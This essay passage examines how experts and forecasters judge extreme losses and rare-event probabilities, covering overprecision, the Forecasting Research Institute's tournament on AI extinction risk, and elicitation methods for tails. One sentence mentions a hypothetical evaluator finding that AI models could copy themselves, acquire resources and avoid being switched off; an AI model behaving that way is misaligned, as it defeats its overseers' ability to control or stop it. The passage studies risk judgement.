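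The paper prints one expert's answers in full. The medians rise smoothly from 242 to 680, while the actual numbers fluctuate between 12 and 823. Of the 26 actual numbers, 18 fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, six of them above the 95th percentile. This expert described a trend and left out most of the variation around it. But all 26 questions concern one series, so the fivefold figure may not hold for other subjects.

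### Why the ranges are too narrow

One explanation is that people judge a range from the few cases they can recall. Suppose someone recalls n past cases and uses the smallest and largest as limits. If the next case comes from the same distribution, it falls outside those limits with probability 2/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. With four cases, that probability is 40%, close to the surprise rates in the early experiments. Someone would need to recall 19 cases to reduce it to 10%, and 999 cases to set an upper limit that only one case in a thousand exceeds.

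People misjudge extreme quantiles even with the historical record in front of them, so poor recall is not the whole problem. In 1973, Brown gave 31 subjects 14 questions, each with extensive historical data. A question about the consumer price index at the end of 1970, for example, included the index for every quarter since 1962. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the true value still fell outside the subjects' 1st-to-99th percentile range 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, subjects could have avoided every such miss by using the historical minimum and maximum as their range, but they trusted their own views more than the data.

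Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and don't move far enough away from it. Asking for the median and quartiles before the extremes should then produce more surprises, but Selvidge found in 1975 that it produced fewer, 8% compared with 16% when the extremes came first. This isn't decisive, because people asked for an extreme first may still silently form a best guess. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards named values and asked for the probability of exceeding them, so people didn't have to move outwards from a best guess. Surprises fell from 34% to 5%. That fits anchoring, but people may have inferred a sensible spread from the named values, and each group had only seven to nine people.

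A third proposed cause applies especially to losses that grow by multiplication. When a quantity rises or falls by a random percentage at each step, gains compound, and after many steps the distribution has a long upper tail even if each step is symmetric. Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden skewness*, tested whether people recognize this. They told 58 undergraduates in London about an asset that started at 100 and was equally likely to rise by 21.2% or fall by 18.9% in each period. The participants chose repeatedly between a bet that paid if the final price exceeded some threshold and a bet that paid with a known probability. If someone switched from the asset bet to a bet with a 10% chance of paying when the threshold reached 500, their choice implied that they put the 90th percentile of the final price at about 500. This method gives people a reason to answer truthfully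 whatever their attitude to risk.

Participants estimated the price after 14 periods fairly well, and about as many overestimated its 90th percentile as underestimated it. For the price after 140 periods, between 72% and 96% of them, depending on the round, underestimated the 90th percentile, and between 89% and 100% underestimated the distance from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Most also overestimated the median. Their answers resemble those of a person who adds the percentage changes instead of multiplying them. Adding gives a median of 261, because the average step is +1.15 over 140 steps. The true median is about 30, because a rise and a fall together multiply the price by 1.212 × 0.811 = 0.983, and the median path has 70 such pairs.

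Of the explanations here, this one has the most direct evidence on upper percentiles, and it also predicts when people will misjudge them. It doesn't explain the errors in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment, because that experiment involved no compounding.

People may also misjudge extremes because of how they perceive them. *Outlier Blindness* (Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford, 2021) assumes that the brain has limited capacity and uses most of it to distinguish values it meets often. Its model predicts that people have trouble telling rare values apart and perceive them as less extreme than they are. In an experiment, 63 students judged which of two grey rectangles was darker. After 40 trials with shades from one part of the scale, they judged pairs from well outside it correctly 61% of the time. Accuracy on the same pairs was 79% when the preceding 40 trials had used similar shades. The difference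 disappeared in a control experiment with only three preceding trials, too few to form an expectation.

The experiment shows convincingly that expectations affect how well people distinguish shades of grey. The authors infer from their model, and from parallels between perception and financial judgement, that people underestimate large losses, but the experiment doesn't show this. The mechanism works on outcomes that people have seen, so it would apply to a catastrophe without precedent only if it affected imagined outcomes in the same way, as the authors suggest it does.

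### When ranges are too wide

Not every experiment finds overprecision. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Quantile Judgments of Lognormal Losses*, gave people the losses from past typhoons and asked them to predict the loss from a future one. The losses followed a lognormal distribution, which makes the task much closer to judging catastrophic risk than answering general-knowledge questions is. People's 50% ranges were too wide, mainly because they set the 75th percentile too high.

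The result is less isolated than it looks. Lichtenstein and colleagues collected figures from the early experiments, and in several of them the middle range was about right or slightly too wide.

| Experiment | Middle 50% range caught the truth | Truth outside 1st-to-99th range |
|---|---|---|
| Hession and McCarthy | 25% | 47% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, two groups before training | 33% | 39% |
| Seaver and colleagues, percentiles | 42% | 34% |
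| Selvidge, seven percentiles | 50% | 7% |
| Selvidge, five percentiles | 56% | 10% |
| Seaver and colleagues, named values | 57% | 5% |
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 2% |

In the last three experiments, even when people gave adequate middle ranges, the true value fell outside their extreme ranges at least twice as often as it should have. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study that found the same pattern in professional auditors. Their 50% and 80% ranges for account balances tended to be too wide, but their 98% ranges contained the true balance only 93% of the time. Wang and Wang's finding about the 75th percentile is therefore compatible with people setting the 99th percentile too low.

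How well people do also depends on the kind of quantity. Selvidge asked questions such as how many of 500 students preferred Scotch to bourbon. On two similar questions, Alpert and Raiffa's students also did much better than usual, with 17% surprises. Pitz asked people for ranges that should contain the true value a third of the time. Their ranges contained it 23% of the time for the populations of countries and 47% of the time for the ages of famous people. People seem to give ranges that are too wide for familiar quantities and too narrow for unfamiliar ones.

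Data may help when the record consists of comparable cases, like the typhoons, and regular feedback probably helps too. In two studies by Murphy and Winkler, weather forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature, and the temperature fell outside those ranges 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other, close to the ideal 25%. But Brown's subjects had data and did badly. Forecasters in a study by Staël von Holstein also did badly when they predicted temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead. No experiment described here varies the data, the format, the quantity and the percentile together, so their separate effects are uncertain.

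A 75th percentile that is too high can make the estimate of an extreme quantile either too low or too high. In the AI example, the lognormal has a median of $1 billion, a 75th percentile of $2.6 billion and a 99.9th percentile of $76 billion. Suppose an expert puts the 75th percentile at $4 billion. If the expert pictures a symmetric bell curve around the same median, the 99.9th percentile is about $15 billion, a fifth of the correct value. If an analyst fits another lognormal to the median and the expert's 75th percentile, the 99.9th percentile is about $570 billion, more than seven times the correct value.

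### Beyond the 99th percentile

Almost all of this evidence concerns percentiles from the 5th to the 95th, with a smaller set of mostly student experiments at the 1st and 99th. The main exception is one of Alpert and Raiffa's groups, which gave 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles in about 500 sets of answers. The true value fell outside these limits 40% of the time, which shows that people can't simply produce a 99.9th percentile on request. This result reveals little about how they picture a tail, because most of the misses would have occurred even with much less extreme limits. The professional panels can't fill the gap either, because a well-calibrated expert who answers ten calibration questions has only about a 1% chance of any true value falling above their 99.9th percentile.

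Claims about the 99.9th percentile are therefore extrapolations, and modest errors at the 90th are a poor guide to the errors further out. In the 140-period experiment, someone who adds the percentage changes would put the 90th percentile at 582, which is 22% below the true value of 746. The same method would put the 99.9th percentile at about 980, when the true value is about 41,000, roughly 42 times as high. Ensthaler and colleagues didn't ask their participants for the 99.9th percentile, so we don't know whether real people would be that far out.

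## How people judge the probability of a named rare event

An expert asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 gives one number, with no median or quartiles to start from. The expected loss is proportional to that number, so it is ten times as large for an answer of 1% as for 0.1%. Ezra Karger directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the largest study of such judgements. He suggests in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

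### Why small probabilities are unstable

People mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with FRI, calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking the question changes the answer. Every elicitation draws attention to its subject, so on this account experts' probability estimates for catastrophes should tend to be too high.

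Morris cites prospect theory as evidence for this, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 theory is mainly about how people choose between gambles when they already know the odds. They choose as if a small probability were larger than it is, but someone can give a stated 1% too much weight in a choice without believing that it is more than 1%.

Psychologists have also found that people tend to overweight a rare event when they read a description of its odds and underweight it when they learn the odds from experience. One reason is that people often never see the event happen. If something has a 1% chance of happening each year, 60% of people who watch for 50 years will never see it. Nobody can have experienced human extinction, so vivid impressions of it all come from descriptions, and people's experience consists only of years in which it didn't happen. An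 expert who works through scenarios and one who trusts the long run of uneventful years could therefore reach very different probabilities from the same facts.

The total can also grow when a question splits an event into its causes, which psychologists call unpacking. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. If asked separately about engineered pathogens, nuclear war started by AI, attacks on infrastructure and everything else, they might answer 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 1%, which add up to 3%. Naming a cause reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. People may also be reluctant to go below the smallest number that feels natural to them. Someone who never answers below 0.5% will give a total of at least 5% across ten causes.

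Splitting an event into successive steps lowers the estimate instead, because the probabilities multiply. Five steps with a 50% chance each give a combined probability of about 3%. An analyst can therefore raise or lower an estimate by choosing how to split the event, even if every individual answer seems reasonable.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to another post Williams wrote with the institute. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants made their forecasts in private, then debated them in teams online, with cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found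 most useful.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

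| Median probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points over four months of debate, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on this convergence. The usual significance test assumes that the forecasts are independent, which they weren't, and news about AI may have changed the forecasts as much as the debate did. Many participants also dropped out. A reader's comment on FRI's announcement gives rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, though Karger thinks those who left would have changed their minds little anyway.

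Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by events. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

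The debates were also uneven. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Some participants complained that slow comment threads were a poor way to settle disagreements. FRI later brought together 22 people for a more intensive exchange, in which they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group started at 25% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.1%. They barely converged, so lack of time was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

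That exchange did show that much of their disagreement about 2100 was about when AI would become dangerous. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at almost all economically important work by 2100 (88% for the worried group, 90% for the sceptics). When asked about the next 1,000 years, and about a wider set of disasters that included the loss of half the population, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%.

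The medians don't represent AI researchers or forecasters in general. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. The question also counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than about 5,000 people survived, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. A reader of Morris's post, Vasco Grilo, guessed that many forecasters were instead picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, and that asking about each stage in turn would produce much lower estimates.

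The tournament shows no clear sign that unpacking inflated the superforecasters' answers. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to 0.46%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. But the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, and the total also included other causes.

### One question, two formats

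FRI also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. Their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When FRI surveyed the same pool of people again using a different format, their estimates were much lower.

| | First survey | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | A percentage | "1 in X", with X left blank |
| Known probabilities shown | None | Ten, including 1 in 2 (a coin toss), 1 in 300,000 (dying from lightning) and 1 in 10 million (a newborn becoming US president) |
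| Occasion | First time of asking | Second time of asking |
| Median, extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Median, extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. In the AI example, a serious incident has an expected loss of $2.7 billion under the lognormal. The expected loss over the period is therefore $135 million if the chance of such an incident is 5%, and $180 if it is 1 in 15 million. The tail models compared earlier changed the expected loss by a factor of 13 at most, so an error this large in the probability would matter far more than the choice of tail model.

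When FRI switched from percentages to odds, it also added the examples and asked a second time, so the result can't show how much each change contributed. People often describe it as the effect of the odds alone. A reader of FRI's announcement proposed testing this by showing the same examples as percentages, so that the lightning risk becomes 0.0003%. If the estimates still fell sharply, the examples would be responsible, not the odds.

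In a further check, FRI removed the lowest example from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Their answer seems to have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", and the figure itself carried little information. The percentages may be no more informative. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Another US survey, described by Rethink Priorities (2024), also found a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1%.

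The lower figures aren't more credible just because people gave them after seeing real probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's yearly chance of dying in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million, based on counts of deaths in a large population. Extinction is a single event with no such record. Someone who gives it a 1 in 15 million chance over almost eight decades would need to be extremely confident that they understand every possible cause. A person who is 99% sure that 1 in 15 million is right, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 1%, should give an overall probability of about 1 in 10,000.

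Examples can also push an answer up. When Karger asked Rodriguez, the interviewer, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true chance of around 1 in 50,000. Karger warned that this was a single case and that examples might not help on average.

### Whether experts are equally exposed

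If the format can change the public's estimate by almost six orders of magnitude, the tournament's estimates of 3% and 0.38% might partly reflect the format too. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to reasoning about probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that the effect could still be large. If the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, both groups would be less affected than the public, but the risk estimates would still change completely.

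The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%, so participants had an anchor close to the experts' eventual median. But the superforecasters saw the same material, and their median was less than a tenth of the experts'. The percentage format didn't confine them to whole numbers either, since their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million.

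The direct test would be to give experts and superforecasters the second format, but Karger said in 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not yet done so. FRI had begun a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, to compare ways of asking about low-probability events whose true frequencies researchers know. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not know whether this would last. FRI's later *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. The institute doesn't appear to have published results since.

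### AI events that forecasters thought unlikely

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Several concerned AI, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to that result and to the results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems).

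| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad these misses are depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models could produce all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the forecast probabilities allow, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The table is therefore strong evidence that superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would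 progress, but not evidence of four separate failures.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

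Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster can score well on such questions by always expecting nothing to happen, and you can't tell from a short record whether they would recognise when an unlikely event was going to happen.

More recent forecasts of AI show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, did better than most, but their extrapolations of existing trends to the end of 2026 were also too slow.

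Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast for 2025 of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the actual score was 40.7%. Its forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some of the boldest forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

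### From missed benchmarks to catastrophe

These misses should raise any estimate of catastrophe that assumes slow AI progress. The superforecasters' answers suggest by how much, since they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 when FRI asked them to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. A fourfold rise would take their estimate from 0.38% to about 1.5%, still half of the experts' 3%.

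The sceptics in the later exchange have a similar reason to reconsider. They expected powerful AI by 2100 and saw considerable danger in the following centuries, so if it arrives decades earlier than they thought, some of that danger would fall in this century. They said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but they saw only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030.

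But an error about when AI will pass a test doesn't imply a similar error about the chance that AI kills everyone. Extinction also depends on what capable systems do, whether people can stop them and whether anyone survives, and an Olympiad medal is little evidence about any of these. The misses also don't show that unlikely events in general happen more often than forecasters expect, since the climate forecasts predicted too much change. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about one in fifty of the events they give a 2% chance will happen. Results at the 2% level are also little evidence about accuracy at 1 in 10,000, where no one has a comparable record.

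The tournament's results don't show which group to trust about extinction either. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters wouldn't favour a high or a low estimate. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback in this field is slow and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

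Older forecasts give some reason to listen to specialists about slow-moving dangers. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, and found that specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists. However, those specialists could learn from several countries that had already built nuclear weapons, and no one forecasting extinction has similar cases to learn from.

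AI systems may eventually judge the probability of rare events better than people do. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unknown how far that success extends to less traditional questions.

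## Questions that draw out an expert's tail

People are poor at naming extreme percentiles, and the small probabilities they give shift with the survey format. An analyst who wants to know how an expert would spread the last 5% of probability (above $10 billion in the AI example) therefore has to choose the question carefully. Several formats make people's ranges less overprecise, but most trials of them go no further out than the 5th and 95th percentiles.

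### Naming the loss instead of the probability

The analyst can fix the loss and ask for its probability (how likely is a serious AI incident to do more than $100 billion of damage?) or fix the probability and ask for the loss. Fixing the loss lets the analyst choose an amount that matters to the decision, such as one that would bankrupt an insurer.

Thresholds may also produce better answers. In a small experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, surprises were much rarer when the researchers named the values. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, cites related work by Winman, Hansson and Juslin on reducing overconfidence by asking people to evaluate a range instead of producing one. But a 2006 review by O'Hagan and colleagues found that neither way of asking was consistently better calibrated. None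 of this evidence covers probabilities beyond the 99th percentile.

A threshold question also needs an exact definition of the events it covers. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (Bousquet, 2010) describes two experts who judged the lifetime of a device used in French nuclear plants. Both gave a median of 250 months, but one gave a 90% range of 200 to 300 months and the other 100 to 500. The first operated a plant and was thinking of one component, while the second sold components and considered many operating conditions. Experts asked about damage above $100 billion need to know which incidents count, whose losses to include, and for how many years afterwards.

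In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed asking fixed-quantile questions about more extreme quantiles. Forecasters would choose the cut-offs themselves, saying for example what number of deaths has a 1% or 0.1% chance. They did not test the proposal, and the poor 99.9th percentiles that Alpert and Raiffa's students gave are a reason to doubt that it would work without a lot of practice.

### Spreading probability over the whole range

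Another approach is to divide all the possible values into bins and have the expert spread 100% across them. Haran, Moore and Morewedge proposed a version called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates) as a simple remedy for overprecision. An expert asked for a 90% range may never think about values outside it, but with SPIES they must put a number on every bin, including the extreme ones. The researchers tested SPIES by deriving 90% ranges from the answers, so they did not test it in the far tail.

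A graphical version gives people 100 markers to stack in columns. In an online experiment, 619 adults watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past and then described what a new sample of 100 from the same source would look like. Some built the sample from markers, while others stated values directly, such as the 90th value when all 100 are ranked from smallest to largest. The average error was 0.94 units with markers and 2.09 without. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the values contained about 82% with markers, but only 48% to 65% when people stated them directly.

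Part of that gap came from confusion. About 60% of the people who stated values gave at least one out of order, for example a 75th ball larger than the 90th. Without those people, individual stated answers were still 26% further off than answers given with markers, though the group averages were as good. Markers helped a great deal with the smallest and largest values. But everyone in the experiment had just seen the data and knew that no number could exceed 10, and an expert on AI damage has neither advantage.

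Bins can also inflate a tail. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) lists a bias called range frequency, the tendency to spread probability too evenly over the categories offered. Suppose the AI question has six bins, running in tenfold steps from below $0.1 billion to above $1 trillion, and an expert's answer gives 90% weight to their lognormal belief and 10% to an even spread across the bins. The stated chance of damage above $100 billion is then 3.4%, almost 70 times the 0.05% that the expert believes.

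Another limit is that each marker is worth 1%, so the expert has to round any smaller probability to 1% or zero. An analyst could avoid this by giving the expert a second set of 100 markers to spread only over losses above $10 billion. Each would then be worth 1% of the 5% probability of such losses, or 0.05%.

### Lowest, highest, best guess and confidence

Under the IDEA protocol, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. They give the range before the best guess. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* traces this order to the three- and four-step question formats used with experts.

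*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-step format on 79 specialists in public health and ecology. The specialists' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, much better than in most earlier studies. In the two relevant studies, the four-step format did better than a three-point format by 0.61 standard deviations, but the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18).

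Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, got similar results from 76 people who forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperature. The typical person's 80% ranges contained 69% of the outcomes. The ranges averaged over small groups contained 69% before discussion and 77% after it.

Letting experts choose their own confidence level may help because people judge some levels better than others. The same paper on interval construction cites a study by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. But when the analyst then rescales the range, they use arithmetic instead of the expert's judgement for the part of the distribution that people find hard to judge.

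Hemming and colleagues state that the four questions were not designed to produce a probability distribution. Experts say how confident they are in the range, but not how the remaining probability is divided between the two sides or how far out it extends. In the AI example, a 90% range with an upper limit of $10 billion might leave a 5% or a 9% chance of larger losses. If losses beyond $10 billion average $30 billion, they contribute $1.5 billion to the expected loss in the first case and $2.7 billion in the second. A fifth question about the chance of exceeding the highest value would establish how the remaining probability is divided.

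### Steps between return levels

Hydrologists have worked further into the tail than most researchers. They use return levels. The 100-year level is the amount of rain that a given year has a 1% chance of exceeding. *A Bayesian Analysis of Extreme Rainfall Data* (Coles and Tawn, 1996) combined 57 years of daily rainfall from a gauge in south-west England with the judgement of a hydrologist, Duncan Reed, who did not consult that gauge's record.

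They asked Reed for a median and a 90th percentile for each of three quantities: the 10-year level, the step up from there to the 100-year level, and the further step to the 1,000-year level. Asking for steps keeps the three answers roughly independent. Because each answer has its own spread, the method also separates uncertainty about the long-run pattern from year-to-year variation in rainfall.

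Reed's medians were 59, 43 and 100 millimetres. The last two are steps, and their ratio indicates how heavy the tail is. Under the standard extreme-value model with a power-law tail, each step is about 10^(1/α) times the one before. Reed's second step is 2.3 times the first, which implies an α of about 2.7. Equal steps would imply an exponential tail.

Coles and Tawn report that adding Reed's judgement halved the width of the 95% interval for the 100-year level. But a narrower interval is better only if the expert is right, and rainfall records are far too short to check a 1,000-year level.

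Coles and Tawn had one check, because Reed had also given 30-, 300- and 3,000-year levels. *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes* (Colman, 2024) reworks the comparison. The model built from Reed's other answers was consistent with Reed's levels at 30 and 300 years. At 3,000 years, its median was 351 millimetres in the original paper and 296 in Colman's reconstruction, while Reed had said 260. Taken at face value, Reed's second set of answers implies an α of about 3.8, which is a noticeably lighter tail than the first set implies.

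Reed told Colman in 2023 that a record from one site can't be trusted much beyond twice its length, whatever the model. Colman concludes that Reed's answers were coherent and that the clash came from Reed's distrust of all such models. Even so, the curve the analysts drew through Reed's answers did not match Reed's beliefs about the far tail. They discovered this only because they had asked for more answers than they needed to draw the curve.

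Many studies never ask experts about the tail. In *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, Bousquet and Keller (2018) had an expert's quartiles of 75, 100 and 150 millimetres for the wettest day of the year at a station in Corsica, and relied on the models and 29 years of data for the shape of the tail. The quartiles alone would have been a poor guide to it, because distributions that match all three exactly can have very different tails. A shifted lognormal that does so has a 100-year level of about 600 millimetres, while a generalised extreme value distribution, the usual model for yearly maximums, gives about 890.

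### Odds, familiar risks and bets

For very small probabilities, an analyst can ask for odds or list familiar risks beside the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its follow-up survey. No published trial appears to show that either method makes the answers more accurate.

An expert can choose between bets instead of stating a probability. Falconer and colleagues describe a probability wheel with a grey slice. The expert chooses between winning a prize if the pointer lands on grey and winning the same prize if the event happens, and the facilitator resizes the slice until the expert has no preference. The slice's share of the wheel is then the expert's probability for the event. Eliciting a full distribution this way takes many choices, which tires experts.

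The wheel works poorly for catastrophes for two reasons. A 0.1% slice is about a third of a degree wide, which is too thin for a useful comparison, and a prize that depends on an economic collapse may be worthless by the time anyone wins it. The wheel is much more practical for probabilities between 1% and 20%, where the slice takes up about 4 to 72 degrees.

Avoiding tiny probabilities may be better than finding a way to express them. Karger and colleagues suggest breaking a rare event into conditional stages, so that forecasters mostly judge moderate probabilities. They also suggest having forecasters practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. Finally, they recommend logical checks, which can reveal errors without waiting for the outcome. For example, a forecaster has made an error if they give war a lower chance over three years than in one of those years.

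### Asking how it could happen

Facilitators can also try to improve the expert's thinking before asking for any number. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* lists the usual methods: feedback, training, incentives, warnings about overconfidence, splitting the task into parts, and prompting people to search their memory more widely. The method most relevant to tails is asking the expert to explain how an extreme outcome could happen. SHELF uses a mild form of this, in which the expert imagines a report of a value just outside the range.

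The evidence is encouraging for ordinary ranges. In Hemming and colleagues' reef study, participants could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate. Of the 45 who changed a range, 25 became better calibrated and 8 worse. The typical width stayed the same, so they did not improve simply by widening their ranges. But the study had no control group, so people might have improved just from having a second try.

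The same prompt could do harm in the tail. An expert whose range is too narrow needs help imagining what lies outside it, but a detailed story about a named disaster can make that disaster seem more likely than it is. Training can also overcorrect. One programme improved intelligence analysts' ranges but made their already underconfident answers to two-choice questions even more underconfident.

A sensible precaution is to ask experts for explanations in both directions before they give a number. An expert who describes how an AI incident could grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in damage should also describe what would normally stop it, such as operators shutting the system down or the damage being confined to one company's customers. We don't know how well this works for extreme losses, because researchers testing such prompts have scored only experts' central ranges.

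### The conditional question

One question uses several of these ideas and fits the tail models directly. Given that an incident has caused more than $10 billion of damage, how likely is it to have caused more than $100 billion? Call the answer r. Under a power law,

r = P(L > $100bn | L > $10bn) = (10/100)^α = 10^(−α), so α = −log₁₀(r).

An answer of 1% corresponds to an α of 2, 3.2% to an α of 1.5, and 7.9% to an α of 1.1. The expert never has to think about α, or about a probability as small as 1 in 2,000. The table shows the expected losses for several possible answers, with the median still $1 billion and the 95th percentile still $10 billion. As before, any loss above the ceiling is counted in the last column as equal to the ceiling.

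| Answer (r) | α | Expected loss, no ceiling | Expected loss, $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | $2.6bn | $2.6bn |
| 3.2% | 1.5 | $3.1bn | $3.1bn |
| 5% | 1.3 | $3.8bn | $3.6bn |
| 7.9% | 1.1 | $7.1bn | $5.1bn |
| 10% | 1.0 | infinite | $6.7bn |
| 20% | 0.7 | infinite | $27bn |

Few experts could say whether they believe 5% or 10%. That difference raises the expected loss from $3.8 billion to infinity without a ceiling, but only nearly doubles it with the ceiling. An analyst who uses this question should set a ceiling before converting the answer, and should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on r being 8% rather than 10%.

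The conversion assumes a power law. To test that assumption, the expert can also be asked how likely damage above $100 billion is to exceed $1 trillion. Under a power law, the answer should match the first one, because only the ratio between the two thresholds matters. The lognormal in the AI example and a power law with an α of 2 both give 1% for the first question, but the lognormal gives only 0.08% for the second. Even a rough answer might reveal that 12-fold difference. An expert who said 1% at the first step with an exponential tail in mind would regard the second step as practically impossible.

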